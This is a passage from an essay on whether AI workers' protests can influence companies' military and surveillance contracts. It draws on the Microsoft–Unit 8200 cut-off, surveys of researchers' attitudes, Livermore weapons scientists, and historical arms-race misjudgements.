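Microsoft made the largest recent concession, which concerned the Israeli military rather than the American government. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's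 cloud service.

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft employees, had been demanding for more than a year that the company end all its contracts with the Israeli military. In late August 2025, some of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four employees that week. On 25 September, Smith told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

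The protesters got a small part of what they had asked for, since Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military. Smith thanked the Guardian and did not credit the protesters. The timing also suggests that the press had more influence, because the cut-off came seven weeks after the article, while employees had campaigned for a long time without this result. But the journalists had relied on leaked company documents and on sources that included Microsoft insiders, so the employees who talked to reporters may have done more to bring about the cut-off than those who occupied an office.

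Microsoft could act partly because it could check the article's claims. It reviewed its own business records, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and found support for parts of the article without reading the customer's files. It would have had much less to check if the work had been on a classified network in Virginia. The unit reportedly moved the data out within days of the article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. The cut-off is only a little over a year old, so it is too early to say whether it will last longer than Google's weapons exclusion did.

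### Does scarce talent give workers power?

In 2019 Hassabis told an interviewer that AI researchers should "vote with their feet", because there were too few of them to go round and so each had a lot of power. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, opens with this remark and tries to explain why activism had worked until then. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, defines bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. He then goes through five things that affect it:

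1. **The product.** Software needs constant maintenance, and a company that sells to the public has to care about public opinion. This favours workers.
2. **The structure of bargaining.** Few tech workers belong to unions, and many have signed agreements not to talk. This favours employers.
3. **The way the company works.** AI labs depend on highly skilled people whom they cannot easily replace. This favours workers.
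4. **The labour market.** In 2020 demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, as salaries showed. This favours workers, for as long as it lasts.
5. **Commitment to acting together.** Belfield thought it fairly high, and cited a small survey in which 16 percent of British AI workers had left a company over products they considered harmful, against 5 percent of tech workers generally.

The account fits 2018 well. It also fits a smaller case from that April, when 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because of its work with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. Fifty people were enough, presumably because a university needs other academics to work with it and the signers gave up almost nothing by joining the boycott.

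The scarcity of AI researchers does not fully explain when protests succeed. Google did not give way in 2026, even though DeepMind has made no layoffs for years and Steinhorn reports that keeping its researchers is a major concern for the company. One possible reason is that scarcity protects only some of the staff. Most of the 4,000 people who signed the Maven petition were not AI researchers, and the engineers who sign such petitions now work in an industry that is cutting jobs. Laura Nolan thinks this is one reason they have less influence. Turner reached a similar view when he decided that he needed ten star researchers, or perhaps only one, rather than a large group.

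The other answer is that the scarcest people did not use their power, at least not visibly. Scarcity puts no pressure on a company until a researcher threatens to leave, and Turner suspected that even a group of star researchers would break up if Google offered a few of them large bonuses to stay. There was plenty of agreement. At a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris in February, a show of hands was almost unanimous for a statement supporting Anthropic, but by Turner's account the organisers never held the promised members' poll, and no statement appeared. So the events of 2026 do not refute Belfield, but they suggest that he was too hopeful about the fifth item on his list. He raised this doubt himself, writing that the people favouring cooperation with the military might turn out to be more united.

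Competition between suppliers is likely to weaken workers' influence. It doesn't make losing staff less harmful to a company, but it makes refusing a customer more harmful, because a competitor gets the money and the customer gets the product anyway. By the time Google accepted all-lawful-uses terms in 2026, xAI and OpenAI had already done so. Competition also makes quitting less meaningful, since a researcher who leaves Google over its work with the Pentagon will find that most other labs work with the Pentagon too. This explains why protests seldom stop a customer from using the technology. Maven and Unit 8200 both found other suppliers. Competition doesn't explain as well why companies give in to protests or refuse, because Google also had rivals in 2018. By Black's account, it had just beaten other "AI heavyweights" to the Maven contract, and it still gave the contract up.

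The cases divide more clearly by whether the government put pressure on the company. In 2018 the Pentagon lost a supplier and did not punish it. In 2026 Google signed two months after the government had tried to drive Anthropic out of its supply chain. Companies had more freedom where there was no such threat. Israel could not do to Microsoft what Washington had done to Anthropic, and nobody had ordered Google to enter a drone competition. OpenAI's addition on surveillance also fits this pattern, since the Pentagon had agreed to it. In an appendix, Belfield treats employees, managers and the government as players who must all consent before AI companies take up weapons work. He assumes that the government would want managers' consent, and does not consider what would happen if it could make refusing harm a company more than losing some researchers would.

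But these are only a few cases, and several things changed at once between 2018 and 2026. Contracts grew, the job market worsened, and Google's leaders became keener on military work before anyone threatened them. Anthropic also refused under the heaviest pressure, so pressure alone does not determine what a company decides.

The product also changed, which may have mattered as much as any of these. For Maven, Google engineers had to build something for the Air Force, and they could refuse. Gemini already existed when the Pentagon asked for it. The researchers had done their part when they improved it for everybody, and Google needed only a few more people to install it. Belfield had noted that workers would lose power if companies moved from research to deploying existing systems. DeepMind's researchers would now have to stop working on Gemini altogether to withhold their labour from the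 Pentagon, which is what the organisers of the "research strikes" have in mind. Liguori thinks no AI lab could withstand such a strike, though she does not think one is close.

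## Were workers misled, or did they believe what suited them?

Most of DeepMind's researchers seem to have kept working there since Google signed its Pentagon deal, just as nearly everyone at Los Alamos stayed after Germany's defeat. Workers may accept a sponsor's account of what their work is for because the sponsor deceived them or because they preferred not to ask. They may have agreed with it before they joined, or those who disagreed may have left. Or they may have looked at the evidence and correctly concluded that the account was true.

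Critics of a weapons programme tend to favour deception or wilful ignorance, while its sponsors favour sound judgement. The explanations lead to different expectations, so it is possible to test them, at least roughly:

| Explanation | What to expect beforehand | What to expect when the facts come out |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Workers believe what the sponsor told them, and people who heard something else do not | Many object or leave |
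| Not asking | Information was within reach and workers did not look for it | Little changes |
| Selection | Workers held the belief before they joined, or those who disagreed have left | Little changes |
| Sound judgement | Well-informed people with no stake in the work agree | Workers change their minds if the evidence has changed |

More than one of these can be true in the same building, and of the same person in different years.

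### When the facts came out

Ken Alibek, the Soviet bioweapons scientist, fits the deception row best, because he stopped believing in an American weapons programme after seeing the American sites. Google's staff in 2018 also fit it fairly well, since thousands of them signed a petition within weeks of learning about Maven from the press. The Chicago scientists fit it about as well, because they trusted the Scientific Panel in June 1945 but fought the May-Johnson bill after reading it.

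Los Alamos does not fit the explanation that workers stayed because they were misled, though the evidence is not conclusive. If a false belief about Germany's bomb program had been keeping people there, more scientists than Rotblat should have left once they learned it was false. But the war with Japan was still going on, and Oppenheimer had offered a new reason to finish the bomb. That reason may have persuaded the people who stayed, or they may have welcomed any reason to continue.

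Staying in a job is also poor evidence of what someone believes. A Google engineer who hates the Pentagon deal may stay because they have a mortgage and see colleagues losing their jobs. Surveys partly avoid this problem, because respondents can disapprove of military work without giving anything up.

### Two surveys from before the boom

In the autumn of 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). About 17 percent of those invited, 524 people, responded, and four in five of them worked in universities. Nearly six in ten strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents objected less to work on surveillance tools, and few strongly opposed work on military logistics.

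Zhang's team also asked what people would do if their own organisation took on work they opposed. For autonomous weapons, about three quarters said they would avoid the project, and about two in five said they would resign or threaten to. Many also said they would speak out, for example by complaining to a superior. Far fewer people have resigned over military contracts than these answers suggest. But threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and neither Maven nor the 2026 deal was openly a contract for autonomous weapons, so respondents could have meant what they said and still have stayed at Google.

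*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020. Only 160 replied. Of those who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

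Willingness to work on a project depended heavily on its purpose. Aiken and colleagues described an imaginary contract and varied what it was for. They found that 86 percent were willing to work on predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, compared with 42 percent for building augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. Each version went to only 19 to 27 people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was too large to attribute to chance.

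The most common response to the battlefield contract was to avoid working on it. Very few people would have resigned or protested in public. Quiet avoidance made sense when military AI was a separate project with its own team, but it is much less useful to someone at DeepMind who improves Gemini for every customer.

Both surveys are now history. The respondents had never seen ChatGPT, and no AI lab had accepted all-lawful-uses terms for a classified network.

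### What respondents did not know

CSET's respondents chose discomfort with how the Pentagon would use their work more often than any other drawback. Gupta (2020), in a summary that shares the report's title, attributes this to a "lack of clarity" about use. The survey doesn't quite support that explanation, because people can also be uncomfortable with a use they understand clearly. One respondent thought that much of the Pentagon's work was "basically pointless murder" and would take no part in it.

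Still, 59 percent of Aiken and colleagues' sample were not at all familiar with any specific Pentagon AI project. CSET, commenting on its own survey, complains that many of the Pentagon's efforts "remain shrouded in mystery" and that this leads people to question the department's motives. Withholding information helps a sponsor only if workers guess at a use they are comfortable with. In 1944 the physicists had assumed the unnamed target was Germany, which most of them could accept. Some of the engineers in 2020 assumed the unnamed use was killer drones, so their ignorance worked against the Pentagon.

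Almost all respondents said they regularly thought about the consequences of the technology they worked on, but only 17 percent always knew who funded their projects. Some employers may not tell them. Others would presumably answer if asked, so some respondents seem not to know because they haven't asked.

Academic researchers can avoid the question of how their work will be used in a more respectable way, by calling it basic research. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) draws on a study by David Widder and colleagues of the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals between 2007 and 2023, which concluded that the label gives scientists moral shelter while enlisting them in a military agenda. Some of the calls openly listed training students "for the defense workforce" as a goal. An applicant who stopped reading such a call at "basic research" could feel that the money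 had no particular purpose, even though the rest of the document showed what the sponsor wanted.

The label seems to work, since a majority of CSET's respondents said they would be more willing to take Pentagon money if it was only for basic research. But this doesn't prove they were fooling themselves. A theorem about learning algorithms is further from use in battle than a targeting program, and someone who knows why the Pentagon pays for it may still think the money is worth taking. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who believe that killing is never reparable and want their colleagues to refuse military funding, would reject that defence. They argue that researchers who benefit from the arrangement are implicated in its results, whatever they intended.

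### Why exposure cannot settle the question

People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon-funded research were more positive about such work than people who had not, especially if they had worked on the funded project themselves. Contact with the Pentagon may have changed their minds, and Gupta suggests two ways this could have happened. They may have found the work more worthwhile than its reputation suggested, or repeated exposure may have made ethically doubtful work seem normal.

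But the same figures could arise if contact changed nobody's mind. In an invented example, a company has 100 engineers, and 40 of them work on a Pentagon project. Afterwards, 30 of these 40 approve of military work, compared with 30 of the other 60. Perhaps 50 of the 100 approved at the start, the company picked the 40 at random, including 20 supporters, and the work won over ten sceptics. Or perhaps 60 approved all along, 30 of them volunteered along with 10 opponents, and nobody changed their mind. Researchers could not tell which had happened from a single survey taken afterwards.

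The CSET survey offers some direct evidence of selection. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected their decisions. The decisions most often affected were where to work and which projects to take, so at least some of the sceptics had kept away. General trust in government could also explain part of the pattern, since people with high political trust were more positive and may have been more willing to take such jobs.

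In their endnotes, Aiken and colleagues say that views differed according to the experience people reported, but not according to whether federal records showed that their current employer had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. They think this is because contracts that people don't know about can't influence them. That is plausible, but people who like the Pentagon may also be more likely to notice and remember that their company worked for it.

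To separate persuasion from selection, a researcher would have to question the same engineers before and after they joined a military project. Ideally, the company would assign them at random. No one seems to have done this with AI workers, and companies that supply armed forces have little reason to allow it.

### What newer surveys add

More recent surveys have asked about related subjects, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the question about resigning. CSET compares its own survey with one that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran in 2021. RAND's 1,178 respondents included software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and at defence contractors. Most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. The response rate was about 1 percent, so people with strong feelings on either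 side may be overrepresented.

The largest survey, from University College London, covered 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). When asked how governments should change their AI spending, respondents strongly favoured healthcare and education and were much less keen on military AI. Two thirds thought the creators of an AI system should have to answer for its effects.

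That last result seems to conflict with the CSET survey, whose respondents held individual researchers least responsible for dealing with AI's harms, well behind governments and companies. But the London survey's wording, "the people who create AI systems", could mean a company's leaders, so a researcher could hold both views without feeling personally responsible. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. This is close to the advice von Neumann gave Feynman.

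These surveys are evidence against selection as an explanation for the whole field. If AI had mostly attracted people who approved of weapons, far fewer researchers would object to autonomous weapons. Selection may still explain a good deal about the smaller teams that adapt models for armed forces, but the surveys provide little evidence about those teams. Over three quarters of the London respondents worked in universities and research organisations, and engineers with security clearances are hard to survey.

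### Learning to live with the bomb at Livermore

In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, to study the scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had designed the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile. In *Nuclear Rites*, he described scientists who were deeply convinced that their work was moral.

A number of Livermore's weapons scientists were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, and according to MIT Technology Review some had joined the protests of the 1960s. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* adds that three quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians. Many came to Livermore because it offered well-funded research without the grant applications and tenure battles of a university, and more freedom to choose their research than a job in industry. These reasons for taking the job don't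 explain how the physicists came to feel at ease with hydrogen bombs.

Gusterson attributes much of what the scientists believed to the laboratory's routines. A newcomer first had to get a security clearance, which Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, describes as a rite of passage. The nuclear tests came later. They were technically very hard, and each success strengthened the designers' shared assumption that competent people could control these weapons. In Gusterson's interpretation, this confidence in the device then extended to the politics around it, and the test became a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Many of the scientists thought their bombs deterred so well that nobody would ever use them. They therefore saw their work as quite different from making napalm, which armies did use.

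*At Peace With The Bomb*, an article by someone who had spent an entire career in the weapons establishment without designing weapons, reports the same belief. The author imagines colleagues at Livermore and Los Alamos saying, "We work on nuclear weapons so that they will never be used," and adds that most of the staff thought this was enough to justify their careers.

The reasoning that Gusterson describes has a gap. A successful test shows that a bomb will explode as its designer predicted. Whether deterrence works depends on what presidents and generals do in a crisis, and the underground tests in Nevada provided no evidence about that. So if the tests did make the scientists more confident in deterrence, the scientists were drawing a conclusion that the tests didn't support.

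The scientists also had reasons to want the belief to be true. Pay and job security were good. The designers loved the technical problem. In an interview with Caldicott, published as *Designed for death*, Gusterson says they lived for refining old designs to make weapons smaller, lighter and more powerful. Leaving was hard because secrecy could prevent them from showing a new employer what they had done. Gusterson told MIT News that they had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense." A scientist in that position who began to doubt deterrence would have had a lot to lose.

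The Livermore scientists' belief in deterrence may have been correct as well as convenient, and evidence about their motives cannot show whether it was. Deterrence was the government's declared policy, many people with no stake in the laboratory accepted it, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nobody had to deceive the scientists for them to believe in it, since officials could repeat the doctrine sincerely and the scientists could read the case against it in the newspapers.

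Gusterson's own change of mind shows that persuasion and selection can both affect the same person. He had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco, but his views began to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school, three years before he moved to Livermore. Because he was partly won over before he arrived, an interviewer who met him at the end of his fieldwork might have overestimated how much living among weapons scientists had changed his mind.

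### Two races against rivals who were not racing

Whether a worker judged a sponsor's account correctly often depends on what an enemy was actually doing. In a 2022 essay, Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who studied activism in AI, argued that American experts had twice thrown themselves into a race that did not exist, first against Germany and then over the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. In November a US government panel warned in the Gaither Report that the Americans were falling behind. By 1958 the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviets to have several hundred such missiles by 1961, possibly as early as 1959. With that many, the Soviets might destroy most of the American bomber fleet on the ground and so prevent retaliation.

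Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, was then a young analyst at RAND. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he describes working seventy-hour weeks on the danger. He and another young colleague stayed out of RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Then in 1961 Ellsberg learned of a new intelligence estimate that, by his account, put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the Americans had about forty.

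Workers on the bomb project were mistaken because they lacked access to secrets, but Ellsberg was misled by the secrets he had access to. He had trusted the estimates partly because they were highly classified. "My clearances had been my undoing," he wrote. Army and Navy analysts had dissented, but according to Belfield the government sidelined them. Their disagreement should have worried a RAND analyst, since the Air Force paid for much of RAND's work and stood to gain from a missile build-up.

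It is less clear that the Air Force deceived anyone. An organisation can overestimate a threat it profits from without anyone in it lying. The only proven deceiver was the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted Americans to believe the Soviets were ahead, and for a few years many did.

Belfield thinks these mistakes mattered because experts had pushed for both programmes and made them possible. He suggests that fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by a decade, and belief in a missile gap may have brought the missile build-up forward by around five years. These are guesses, and the Soviet Union or Britain, which also had able physicists, might have built a bomb in the 1940s anyway.

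### Was the fear reasonable?

The main reply to Belfield is that people have to act on what they know at the time, so a decision can be right even if the danger proves to have been imaginary. Suppose that a physicist in 1941 put the chance of a German bomb at only one in ten. An American bomb would then probably turn out to be unnecessary, but a Hitler with the only atomic bomb would have been so terrible that even a one-in-ten chance of it could justify the effort.

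Belfield accepts this for the early years. He says the scientists were arguably right, given what they knew then, to join a project meant to deter Hitler. Readers also objected that he had chosen two cases that suited his argument, since experts underestimate rivals too. Some American officials had expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take a decade, but it took four years. Belfield replied that he had meant to give a cautionary example and had not tried to show how common such mistakes are. That is a fair answer, but it means his essay gives no reason to think the next alarm about a rival will be false.

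His argument is stronger for the period after the facts were known. If a one-in-ten chance of a German bomb justified the work, a chance close to zero required a new justification. The Americans did not stop in late 1944, when Alsos reported from Strasbourg, or cut back their missiles after 1961. By the test in the table, sound judgement should have led people to reconsider. Some may have done so and decided that ending the war with Japan was reason enough. But Rotblat believed that most of his colleagues had left such questions to others, and if he was right, the reasonable fears of 1941 do not excuse them.

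### The race with China

Belfield worried that people in AI would make the same mistake. He thought they might become convinced that a rival, most likely China, could be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They might then support a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost 0.4 percent of US national income a year, equivalent to about $84 billion when he wrote. If China turned out not to be racing, the Americans would have rushed a dangerous technology unnecessarily.

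The comparison with the missile gap has become weaker since then. Chinese companies build advanced models, as DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed, so AI researchers who think American labs have serious Chinese competitors are correct. Researchers can also download and test some of these models, while RAND analysts could not inspect Soviet missiles.

But people who invoke the race with China often mean much more than that. They may mean that the Chinese government is making an all-out effort to gain a decisive military lead, which is hard to verify from outside. Or they may mean that an American lab has to accept a particular Pentagon use, such as weapons with little human oversight, because China would otherwise win. The second claim is even harder to support, because it depends on how much the use would help and whether the Pentagon could do without that lab. A downloaded model doesn't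 help answer either question. An OpenAI or Google researcher could reasonably accept that democracies should lead in AI and still want evidence that an all-lawful-uses contract helps them do so.

The claim that other countries are building AI weapons is persuasive to the public. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll from that spring of 3,128 American adults, in which 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53 percent if other countries were building them.

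AI professionals may be harder to persuade. In the CSET survey, 40 percent of those who already felt positive about Pentagon work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it. Only 9 percent of those who felt negative (three of 33) said so. A manager who talks about China may therefore mostly be encouraging staff who already agreed, at least if attitudes have not changed much since 2020. Few researchers seem to have been worried mainly about the race in the summer of 2024. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them for their biggest worry about AI, only 0.2 percent of the answers concerned geopolitics.

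It is also uncertain whether the government knows much more about the race than the labs do. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, includes a comment from only one respondent that policymakers depend on "industry voices" and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". If that is even partly right, some of what officials tell AI companies about Chinese progress may have come from AI companies, so a researcher who hears the same warning from both may not be hearing it from two independent sources.
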